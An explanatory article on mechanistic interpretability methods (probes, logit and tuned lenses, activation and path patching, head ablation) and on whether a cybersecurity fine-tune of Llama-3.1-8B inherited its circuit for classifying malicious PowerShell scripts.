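# Inherited classification circuits in fine-tuned descendants of a shared base model

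## Circuits, classification and model lineages

Developers rarely train a large language model from scratch for each new purpose. Instead, they train an existing model further on conversations, text from one field, or a stronger model's worked answers. This further training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense, adjusts the existing model's weights (its learned numbers). A fine-tuned model's ability to label scripts as malicious or refuse harmful requests may therefore come from its latest training or from mechanisms inherited from an earlier model.

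Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a neural network computes between input and output, have begun comparing related models part by part to determine whether classification circuits survive fine-tuning. If a circuit survives, a monitoring tool built for the original model may still work on the fine-tuned one, and so may an attack. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and some of it comes from preprints by a single author.

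### From text to a class label

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head gathers information from earlier positions and copies it, in transformed form, to the current one. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at a single position and has no access to the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after L layers as a plain sum, where h(0) is the vector of the input token:

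> h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Each Attn term is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Researchers number the heads within each layer, so L12H15 means layer 12, head 15.

Suppose a prompt contains a script and ends with a request to label it malicious or benign. The label comes out at the last position. Evidence from the middle of the script has to reach that position somehow, and only attention heads can carry it there. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. For a two-way classification only two of these scores matter, and their difference is the margin:

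> margin = logit("malicious") − logit("benign")

A positive margin means "malicious" and a negative one "benign". The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the margin, so a margin of 3.56 makes "malicious" about 35 times as probable as "benign".

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is nearly a sum too, with some components raising it and others lowering it. A normalisation step before the output matrix rescales every contribution, so the sum is exact only once that scale is fixed for a given input. Adding up direct contributions does not identify the components responsible for a label, because a head in an early layer may contribute almost nothing to the margin itself and still decide the outcome by changing what later heads attend to. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to detect such effects.

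### Circuits and the two tests of them

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that causally accounts for one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. In the full model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by an average of 3.56. With everything outside the circuit disabled, 87 percent of this margin remained, a share called the circuit's faithfulness.

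The same idea applies to this task, although it is not strictly classification. A detection circuit carries the evidence for a class and is separate from what the model then does with that evidence, such as printing a label or refusing.

Researchers test a proposed circuit in two ways. A component is necessary if the behaviour weakens when they remove it. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when they put its activation in. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, a study of malware classification, applies the second test by copying activations from a run on a malicious script into a run on a benign one and seeing whether the malicious verdict follows, a technique known as patching. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly: they replace the activations of everything except the circuit and ask how much behaviour is left. Their two scores, with M standing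 for a measure of performance such as the average margin, are

> necessity = 1 − M(circuit disabled) / M(full model)
>
> sufficiency = M(all but the circuit disabled) / M(full model)

The two versions of sufficiency can give different results because a patched component still operates alongside the rest of the model, while an isolated circuit operates without it.

Removing a component from a transformer also requires choosing what to put in place of its output. Researchers use zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. Wang and colleagues used averages because they found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant. The choice does not always matter much. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the same components under all three conventions changed the same predictions to within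 seven percentage points.

The same work shows that the size of components' contributions is a poor guide to whether they can reproduce a prediction by themselves. A search typically found eight components, out of 46,080, that could. In a comparison on 115 predictions, the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the token 7 percent of the time, and eight picked at random never did.

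### Why backup components split the tests

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the margin fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads normally perform the last step of the task. Other heads that usually do little of this copying had taken it over, and the researchers named the eight strongest of them backup name movers.

They describe a toy model with two separate circuits, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. The full model has a margin of 4. Disabling A leaves the margin at 4 because B is still running, so A's necessity is 0. Disabling everything except A also leaves the margin at 4, so A's sufficiency is 1. If the model instead needs both circuits, the margin falls to 0 whether A is disabled or left on its own, so A's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0. We can therefore conclude little from a low score on one test until we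 have run the other.

Running either test once also fails to reveal the backups. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a redundant component may affect the behaviour only after the primary circuit has been removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore searches for backups by removing the known circuit, measuring again the effect of removing each remaining head, and ranking the heads by how much that effect has grown. The method recovered the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented and extended circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

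Backups are not universal, though. Wang and colleagues suspected that theirs came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them, and they left open whether other models would have backups too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It reports that a second search, run after the main circuit was deleted, found almost nothing in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, but the result is evidence against a compact one.

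Ablation alone cannot show whether a head has kept its role after fine-tuning. If disabling a head does heavy damage in one model but little in its fine-tuned descendant, the head may have lost its role, or it may work exactly as before while fine-tuning has strengthened a second route alongside it.

### Parents, children and siblings

A base model is a pretrained model from which developers train others. Any model made from it by further training is a descendant, whether the method is more pretraining on new text, instruction tuning, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), or LoRA (training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged). A descendant's parent is the model it was directly trained from. Siblings are two descendants of the same base model, neither trained from the other.

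Llama-3.1-8B, an open model released by Meta, has a large family, of which a few members are enough here:

- Llama-3.1-8B, the base model
  - Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model
  - DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model
  - Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model from Cisco
    - Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct
    - Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning

The branches were trained quite differently. Meta made the chat model with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the base, using 800,000 samples. They started the 70-billion version from an instruction-tuned Llama, so models with the same product name can have different kinds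 of parent. Foundation-Sec-8B comes from continued pretraining on 5.1 billion tokens of security text, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025).

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are separate instruction-tuned descendants of the same Llama base model, although Fetterman, who compares them, calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base of the security model. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, built the security model from Foundation-Sec-8B. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, trace Foundation-Sec-8B to the Llama base.

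Comparing a parent model with its child can prove more than comparing two siblings. One known course of training separates a parent from its child, so any difference between them comes from that training, and a component that works the same way in both has survived it. Siblings were trained separately from the same base, so a difference could come from either one's training. For example, if a head matters more in the security model than in Meta's chat model, security training may have raised its importance, or Meta's instruction tuning may have lowered it.

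Sibling models may be similar because they learned the same thing separately after they diverged, rather than because they inherited it. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that even independently trained models arrive at similar algorithms, so a shared algorithm is weak evidence of descent. A shared location is much stronger evidence. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so the numbering of the heads is arbitrary, and two networks trained from different random weights would place the same function in head 15 of layer 12 only by chance. When siblings use the same head for the same function, common ancestry is the natural explanation. Even so, the ancestor may have supplied only a starting point, which both courses of training then developed in the same direction. Ruling that out requires testing the base model itself.

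Such a test is difficult because base models do not reliably follow instructions. When Kassianik and colleagues evaluated models on security questions, they included five worked examples in each prompt for the base models and none for the instruction-tuned models. Doing the same when comparing circuits would change the prompt as well as the model. Comparing sibling models that both accept the same plain instruction avoids this problem, but the relationship between siblings is less clear.

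### Five meanings of "the circuit was inherited"

The claim that a descendant inherited a circuit can mean at least five things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The class can still be read from the activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, separates malicious from benign inputs in the descendant as it did in the base. This shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give that as a reason to prefer circuits to probes.

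2. The same layers matter. Interventions at a given depth change the label in both models. A layer contains many heads and an MLP block, however, and the work could have passed from some of them to others.

3. The same heads matter. Disabling or patching L12H15, say, moves the margin in both models. What feeds that head, and what later components do with its output, may still have changed.

4. The same connections matter. Information takes the same path, from the same earlier components to the same later ones. A path can stay in place while the signal on it changes, for example when a head that used to respond to any download command comes to respond to only one spelling of it.

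5. The components do the same job. They respond to the same features of the input, and their output has the same effect on the label. Identity of heads cannot establish this alone, since, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress, one attention head can serve several unrelated functions.

A function can persist after the components that performed it change, so the list is not quite a strict progression. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits across saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Individual heads began performing a function and later stopped as other heads took over, but the algorithm for the name task stayed the same. The study did not cover fine-tuning, which is usually far shorter. Still, its result means that a missing head does not prove the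 mechanism is missing. It also means that the fifth meaning is stricter than survival of the algorithm, since it requires the same components in the same role.

Researchers have tested different items on this list in different settings. Some have applied a base model's probe for harmful requests to its successors to test whether the class is still readable. Studies of multiple-choice answers test whether the deciding layer has moved, and the comparison of the two security classifiers examines individual heads. Studies of arithmetic trace the connections, while studies of entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where) examine what each component does in the most detail. A positive result on one item does not establish the stronger ones.

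## How to find the layer where a decision is formed

Researchers who compare related models often report that a decision forms at a certain layer, or that fine-tuning has moved it to another one. Such a report can mean at least three things:

- A probe can read the class from the activations at layer k.
- The output depends causally on the state at layer k, so that changing the state changes the label.
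- The label token already leads at layer k, so the model would print it if it skipped the remaining layers.

Each meaning has its own methods, and those methods can identify layers that are far apart, even on the same model and prompts. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found this kind of disagreement in models of 12, 28 and 64 layers, using words with two senses, such as "bank", rather than classes. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers. The median cosine distance there was 0.63 (0 means that two vectors point the same way), compared with 0.38 in the early layers and 0.42 in the late ones. The model's next-token predictions, however, differed most in the late layers. We would say that the model settles the sense about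 halfway up if we go by distance, but near the top if we go by predictions.

Anyone comparing a base model with its descendant has to use the same method on both, at the same token position. Otherwise, a change of method can be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Probes at every layer

To find out where the class is readable, researchers run the model on scripts whose labels they know and save the residual-stream vector h(k) after every layer k. They then train a separate linear probe for each layer. The probe has a weight vector w(k) and a constant b(k), and its estimate is

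> P(malicious) = σ(w(k) · h(k) + b(k))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measured on scripts outside the training set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious script scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model computed. The vectors in Llama-3.1-8B hold 4,096 numbers each, and a probing dataset may hold only a few hundred examples. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which researchers train the same probe on shuffled labels and compute its selectivity:

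> selectivity = accuracy(true labels) − accuracy(shuffled labels)

A probe that reaches 95 percent on the true labels and 90 percent on shuffled ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could have learned almost any labelling. The shuffled-label probe should do no better than chance on new scripts. If it does better, copies of the same script may be in both the training set and the test set.

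Shuffling the labels does not catch a probe that relies on a real cue other than the class. If all the malicious scripts come from one collection and all the benign ones from another, a probe could score well just by recognising the collection. Shuffled labels no longer match the collections, so the control's accuracy would drop to chance and the probe would look sound.

Holding out whole malware categories is a stricter check. Researchers might train the probe on downloaders and keyloggers and test it on ransomware, with benign scripts from the same source in both sets. If the AUC falls towards 0.5, the probe learned features specific to the training categories rather than a general signal of malice.

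Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared what probes could read from a model with the model's answers. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a 28-layer chat model, 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. Physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. The model replied in free text, and the researchers counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

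By that count the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent. The probes used the average of the vectors at all input positions, and the researchers scored them by five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the messages and testing on the rest, in rotation). The probes' AUC was between 0.954 and 0.982 at every layer.

Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but that figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUC, which is on a different scale. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The best probe, at layer 23, classified 96 percent of the messages correctly, while the model's replies were right for 70 percent. The probe made 15 errors in all, so it must have been right about at least 64 of the 79 hazards that the model missed. A refined search of the replies raises the model's detection rate to 73 percent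 and leaves 39 missed hazards, of which the probe caught at least 24.

The probe's score is also open to doubt. A physician wrote half of the messages, and 66 percent of those were hazards. The other half came from real Medicaid patients, and only 6 percent of those were hazards. A probe that recognised only each message's source would have an AUC of about 0.83. The AUC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where an average over all positions probably holds little more than which words occur. The researchers report no shuffled-label control and no test on held-out categories, although the physician's messages covered 18 kinds of hazard. The study does support the narrower claim that a class can be readable from a model's activations even when the model's answer contradicts it.

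Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses what a probe reads. They remove the probe's direction w from the state h and run the rest of the model:

> h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If the label changes, the information along w mattered. If it doesn't, Barez and colleagues caution that the model may still have used that information, since it may hold a second copy along another direction.

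Basu and colleagues did not run this test. They added a direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it did no better than a random direction. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many candidate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the 20 most strongly associated features to values typical of detected hazards changed no outcomes. This null result is weak evidence about the model because they trained the autoencoder on only 400 messages, so its features may be poor.

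### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens shows which label leads at a given layer. It applies the output matrix, which the model itself uses only after the last layer, to the vector at layer k. If u(malicious) and u(benign) are the rows of that matrix for the two labels, then

> lens margin(k) = (u(malicious) − u(benign)) · h(k)

with h(k) normalised as it would be at the top of the stack. The method needs no training and no second prompt, and a single run gives the margin at every layer.

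The lens can fail badly when the intermediate layers express the class along directions that the output matrix does not use. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an extreme case from physics. Their model, a transformer with 1.3 million parameters, classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions in an accelerator produce, by whether they began with a top quark or with a lighter quark or a gluon. It has four layers of attention among the particles, followed by two class-attention layers that gather the result. The researchers applied the lens and trained a probe at each depth, using 7,000 simulated jets for training and 3,000 for testing.

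| Depth | AUC of the logit lens | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class layer 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class layer 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The probes show that nearly all the readable evidence about the class was there after the first particle layer. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the first class layer mainly rotates this existing signal into the directions that the output matrix reads. From the lens alone, we might wrongly conclude that the particle layers hold no reliable evidence and that the model decides in one step at the first class layer. The AUC of 0.111 should itself raise suspicion, because a value far below 0.5 means that the ranking is consistently backwards. Reversing the scores would give 0.889.

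The mismatch is probably milder in language models, where the last token's residual stream runs continuously from the input to the output matrix. Rai and Ganguly had to average the particle vectors before applying the output matrix, which normally receives only the class layers' output. Even in a language model, a flat lens margin doesn't prove that a layer lacks evidence.

The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix A(k) and a constant vector c(k):

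> tuned-lens logits(k) = W · (A(k) h(k) + c(k))

Here W is the model's output matrix. Researchers train A(k) and c(k) to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, so the translation may learn to predict the final answer from early cues before the model has computed it. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the plain lens does. They also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained translation with the average effect that small changes at layer k have on the final layer. The Jacobian lens works best in the intermediate layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

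All of these lenses work on single tokens, so the prompt has to call for a one-token label. Basu and colleagues tracked words such as "911" and "emergency" through the layers of the medical model. Even for hazards that the model went on to flag, these words had an average rank of 13,380 out of 152,064 tokens at the last layer, because the model was about to write a sentence that was unlikely to start with one of them.

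### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the same difference of label vectors to the output of one component. If a(c) is the vector that head or MLP block c adds to the residual stream at the last token, its direct contribution to the margin is

> contribution(c) = (u(malicious) − u(benign)) · a(c) / s

where s is the scale that the final normalisation sets on that run. If we use the same s throughout, the rise in the lens margin from one layer to the next is exactly the total contribution of the heads and the MLP block in between.

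Both methods therefore miss a head's effects through later components. Direct logit attribution can also credit a component that carries no evidence about whether a script is malicious. For example, a head may add 1.5 to the margin on every script, perhaps because the wording of the question favours one label, which shifts the model's threshold. Researchers can detect such a head by comparing its average contribution on malicious scripts with its average on benign ones.

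### Patching the last token, layer by layer

To find out what the output depends on, researchers usually patch the residual stream. They choose a malicious and a benign prompt with the same number of tokens, so that the positions correspond, and save the states from a run on each. They then run the malicious prompt again, replace the last token's state after layer k with the one from the benign run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Repeating this for every k gives a series of patched margins m(k). The share of the decision that the patch has moved is

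> share(k) = (m(malicious) − m(k)) / (m(malicious) − m(benign))

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it produced the full benign margin. Researchers studying related models can also take the replacement state from the other model, a variant called cross-model patching.

Patching a state into another prompt can give a different result from what the logit lens suggests. In *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for such experiments, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) patch the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20 into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands. The model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that same state, so the top-ranked token at one position is not always the one the state leads the model to produce after further processing.

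The position of the patch matters as much as the layer. Before the first layer, the last token is the same in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing and the share is 0. After the last layer, that token's state alone determines the label, so patching it brings the share to 1. Because these endpoints are fixed, only the layers where the share rises are informative. If researchers patched every position at once, the share would be 1 at every layer, because the rest of the computation would be identical to that of the benign run.

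This complicates a finding of Scott and colleagues, who swapped states between sentences that use the same word in different senses. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped with those of the other sentence by about 24 percent after swaps in the early layers and by 95 percent after swaps in the late layers. They take this as evidence that the late layers determine the output. But if they patched the position where they read the prediction, the late figure was bound to be near 100 percent. The rise to between 66 and 69 percent in the middle layers is more informative.

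The share becomes unreliable when the two unpatched margins are close together. Barez and colleagues warn that a denominator near zero can push the share far above 1 or below 0. Rai and Ganguly, using a similar formula, report a score of +4.25 for one head. Their average logit differences were +0.021 on the original jets and +0.089 on the corrupted ones, a gap of only −0.068. If the score is a ratio of those averages, +4.25 corresponds to a change of about 0.29, whereas the average outputs for the two jet classes are about 6 apart. Publishing the raw margins next to the shares would let readers notice such cases.

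The choice of second prompt also affects the result. Rai and Ganguly tried adding random noise to their inputs, but at every noise level the model assigned high confidence to the same class, probably because the inputs no longer resembled its training data, so they used particles from other real jets instead. Even a real benign script differs from the malicious one in more than its class, and patching transfers those differences too. A useful control is to patch in the state from a second malicious script, which should barely change the margin.

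### A worked example

Consider an invented model with five layers, numbered 0 to 4. All the figures here are invented too. The margin is +4 on a malicious script and −2 on a matching benign one, so the two runs are 6 apart. Researchers patch benign states into the malicious run at the last token:

| Patched after layer | Margin m | Share moved, (4 − m)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
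| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.97 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 1.00 |

They also train probes on the average over all token positions, and the probe at layer 1 predicts the class with an AUC of 0.95. The lens margin at the last token stays near zero through layer 2 and rises at layers 3 and 4. The three methods therefore give different locations for the decision: layer 1 with the probe, layers 2 and 3 with patching, and layers 3 and 4 with the lens.

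All three answers are correct, and one sequence of events can explain them. In layers 0 and 1, the model detects suspicious commands at the tokens where they occur, in the middle of the script. The probe's average includes those tokens, so it can read the class in these early layers. The last token has received almost none of this evidence by then, so replacing its state moves only 2 percent of the decision.

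Attention heads in layers 2 and 3 then copy the evidence to the last token. A benign patch after layer 2 moves half of the decision, because the heads in layer 3 still copy the rest of the evidence from the malicious script's tokens. The evidence arrives in a form close to "this script downloads and runs a file", which is not aligned with the two label vectors. The lens margin therefore stays flat until layers 3 and 4 turn the evidence into a preference for one word.

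If the probe had scored 0.95 at layer 1 using the last token alone, the explanation would have to be different. The last token would then contain some information about the class, but the later layers would make almost no use of it. Researchers can locate the evidence the model does use by patching the script's own tokens after layer 1. If the model relies on those tokens, replacing their states with benign ones should move the margin most of the way to −2.

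The patching results alone can also give two different decision layers, depending on the criterion. The share reaches one half at layer 2. The label flips to "benign" only when the margin drops below zero, which requires a share above 4/6, or about 0.67. This first happens at layer 3. When researchers report a single decision layer for a model, such as the Hard Decision Layer in work on multiple-choice answers, we need to know which criterion they used.

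When researchers compare related models, their conclusion can depend on the method they use. If fine-tuning on labelled scripts led layer 2 of a descendant to write its evidence directly along the label vectors, the lens margin would rise one layer earlier, but the patching results could stay the same. Researchers who used only a lens would report that fine-tuning had moved the decision, even though the evidence still reached the last token at the same layer as before.

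### From a layer to its heads

In the invented model, the share jumps from 0.02 to 0.50 across layer 2. Only attention can bring information from other positions, so one or more heads in that layer must have moved the evidence to the last token. Researchers can find them by patching each head's output separately at that token. If one head accounts for most of the jump, they can then trace where its information comes from and which later components use it.

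Path patching does this by testing one connection at a time. To measure how much head i affects the label through a later head j, researchers typically proceed in three steps:

1. They run the model on the malicious and the benign prompt and save the output of every head.
2. They run the malicious prompt again with the benign output of head i, keep all the other heads at their saved values, and record the input that head j now receives.
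3. They run the malicious prompt once more, give this altered input to head j alone, and let everything after it compute normally.

The drop in the margin from the original run is the effect of the connection. Keeping the other heads fixed in the second step is essential because the result would otherwise include every indirect route from i to j. Rai and Ganguly use the name path patching for a looser procedure. They describe replacing the output of one head and letting the heads in between respond, so their figures also cover indirect routes. They also measure the change in the later head's output instead of the label, and a head's output can change a great deal without affecting the class.

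The number of runs grows quickly as the search becomes finer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so for each pair of prompts, patching each layer separately takes 32 runs and patching each head separately takes 1,024. Patching each connection between heads in different layers would take about half a million runs, before counting the MLP blocks. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of all connections at once from gradients, with methods such as EAP-IG, and then check the most important ones by patching.

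Head ablation measures how far the margin falls when researchers disable a head. Rai and Ganguly zeroed each of the 16 heads in the particle layers in turn, in five copies of their model trained from different random seeds. Disabling either of the two most important heads lowered the average logit difference on top-quark jets by about 1.5, and the ranking of heads was stable across the copies. When they kept only the six highest-ranked heads, the AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model.

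They then compared the chosen set with 200 randomly picked sets of six heads, a check that many circuit studies lack. The random sets had an average AUC of 0.869, and eight did at least as well as the chosen set, so the ranking had found one of many good sets.

Disabling heads in pairs can help detect backups, but the results are easy to misread. In the earlier toy model, disabling both circuits does more damage than the sum of the separate damages when either circuit is enough, and less when the model needs both. Rai and Ganguly found joint damage below the sum for most pairs and interpret it as a sign of redundancy, but by the logic of the toy model, it points to heads that depend on each other.

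Some of their pair figures may also contain an error. In all four pairs from the same layer, the joint damage matches the damage from disabling just one of the two heads. This would happen if the code had switched the first head back on when it disabled the second.

Researchers sometimes ablate a whole layer instead. They can remove only what that layer adds to the residual stream, or they can set the stream itself to zero, which also erases what every earlier layer added. Scott and colleagues zeroed the stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, this removed 95 to 100 percent of the difference between the two predictions in the early, middle and late layers alike, so the test could not single out any part of the model.

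### The methods compared

In the table, a run is one pass of the model over one prompt.

| Method | What it establishes | What it cannot establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at every layer | The class is readable at that layer and position | That the model uses the information; without held-out categories, that the probe reads the class and not a related cue | One run per labelled example, and one small classifier per layer for the true labels and for each control |
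| Logit lens | Which label would win if the model skipped the later layers | That a layer with a flat margin lacks evidence | One run |
| Tuned lens | Which final answer a trained translation can predict from that layer | That the model itself had reached the answer by then | One run, after training a translation for each layer |
| Direct logit attribution | How much one component adds to the margin directly | What the component does through later components | One run, and a second for comparison with the other class |
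| Patching the last token | How much of the decision depends on the last token's state after each layer | Which component delivered the evidence, or what the other positions hold | Two runs per prompt pair, plus one for each layer |
| Path patching | How much the label depends on one particular connection | What the signal on that connection represents | About two runs for each connection and prompt pair |
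| Head ablation | How much the margin falls without a given head | That a head has no role when the margin holds, since a backup may have replaced it | One run for each head and prompt |

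## Malicious PowerShell scripts: the circuit two related models share

PowerShell is Microsoft's command shell and scripting language for Windows. Administrators use it to install software and manage machines, and attackers use the same commands to download and run malware. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, examined how two chat models, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tell these uses apart. The models have the same architecture, so he could compare their attention heads one by one. In his June 2026 preprint, he concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited its classification circuit from Llama and security training then concentrated the circuit in fewer heads.

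The heads match closely enough to point to a common origin. Whether security training concentrated the circuit is much less certain, because Cisco did not build its model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Pairing scripts that use the same commands

Fetterman began with 2,556 labelled scripts from an earlier study of malware detection, about half of them malicious. He capped script length at 12,000 characters so that a few very long scripts would not dominate the results. He then sorted the scripts into seven families by the suspicious command they contain, and paired malicious scripts with benign ones of similar length from the same family.

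In a post for Cisco, Fetterman points out that commands such as DownloadString and Invoke-WebRequest also appear in ordinary administrative code, so a good classifier has to use the surrounding context. This is why both scripts in a pair contain the same command. If he had paired a malicious script that calls DownloadFile with a benign one that only lists a folder's contents, patching between them would pick out heads that respond to the word DownloadFile, and those heads might be useless for telling an attack from a software update. When both scripts contain the command, the difference in the label has to come from something else, such as the address of the file or what the script does with it afterwards.

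Paired scripts with the same command still differ in many other words. Malicious scripts may also share a recognisable style that has little to do with what they do, and a head that responds to that style would pass this test.

Fetterman kept the 293 of 380 candidate pairs in which the model classified both scripts correctly before any intervention. This makes the results easier to interpret, because every flipped label is a correct answer that the intervention made wrong. But the circuit describes only how the model processes scripts it classifies correctly, and the model may process the others differently. The 293 pairs contain 456 different scripts instead of the 586 they would contain without reuse, so the pairs are not fully independent evidence.

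### Narrowing the search to a few heads

Fetterman reached the circuit in four steps:

1. He looked for candidate heads on a small number of discovery pairs. This turned up several heads in layer 0, especially L0H11 and L0H9. He treats the result as a lead and not as evidence.
2. He traced how much each head adds along a "malicious direction", a direction in the model's activations that separates malicious from benign scripts.
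3. He patched groups of heads and connections together, using activations from the other script in the pair.
4. He ablated groups of heads.

The second step works like direct logit attribution, but uses the malicious direction instead of the difference between the two label vectors. It can therefore find heads whose evidence does not yet point towards either label word. The trace led to layer 12, especially to heads L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28.

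The last two steps use groups of heads to guard against backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. If four heads carry overlapping evidence, patching only one may change very little.

The smallest route that held up on the 293 pairs runs from L0H11 to three heads in layer 12:

> L0H11 → L12H15, L12H5, L12H4

Before patching, the average margin on the malicious scripts was 4.71, or odds of about 111 to 1 in favour of the malicious label. Patching this route lowered the margin by about 77 percent, to 1.10, or odds of about 3 to 1. The label flipped to benign in 87 of the 293 pairs.

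L0H11 is an odd starting point for such a route because a head in layer 0 receives the token vectors before any other layer has processed them. It can pass on which tokens occur but little about how they fit together. Fetterman calls L0H11 an early detector. Both scripts in a pair contain the shared command, so its presence cannot distinguish them, and any evidence L0H11 carries about the class must also involve other tokens.

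Fetterman found a somewhat stronger effect with four layer 12 heads (L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28). Patching them cut the average margin by about 81 percent, to 0.89. Going by the rates he gives for each family, this flipped about 87 labels, nearly the same total as before, although some families had more flips and others had fewer.

The role of a fifth head, L12H2, is less clear. It strengthened some of the grouped ablations but weakened the main patching result. Fetterman reports results for a "Top-5" group, but the caption lists the same four heads as the group without L12H2. The two sets of figures differ, so the missing fifth head is presumably L12H2. If so, adding it left the average drop in the margin almost unchanged at 3.81 and cut the number of flips from about 87 to about 78. Fetterman treats L12H2 as a helper that matters for some command families and leaves it out of the core.

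The late heads are all in layer 12, so their evidence is in the residual stream by the time it enters layer 13. Fetterman calls this point the classification boundary. It marks a boundary in his patching results, but the model may not have chosen a label by then. There are 19 layers after it, and the MLP blocks before it also affect how the evidence counts.

### Half of the pairs come from one family

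The averages hide large differences between the seven families. The table gives the results for the smaller route, which starts at L0H11. Base64 encodes data as ordinary letters and digits, and attackers often use it to disguise commands.

| Command | What it does | Pairs | Average drop in margin | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | Saves a file from the internet | 146 | 4.84 | 20% |
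| DownloadString | Reads text from the internet into memory | 43 | 3.77 | 44% |
| FromBase64String | Decodes Base64 data | 35 | 1.19 | 37% |
| IEX | Short name for Invoke-Expression | 25 | 3.03 | 32% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | Sends a request to a web address | 19 | 1.92 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | Runs a piece of text as code | 18 | 1.46 | 50% |
| -EncodedCommand | Runs a command supplied in Base64 | 7 | 1.41 | 0% |

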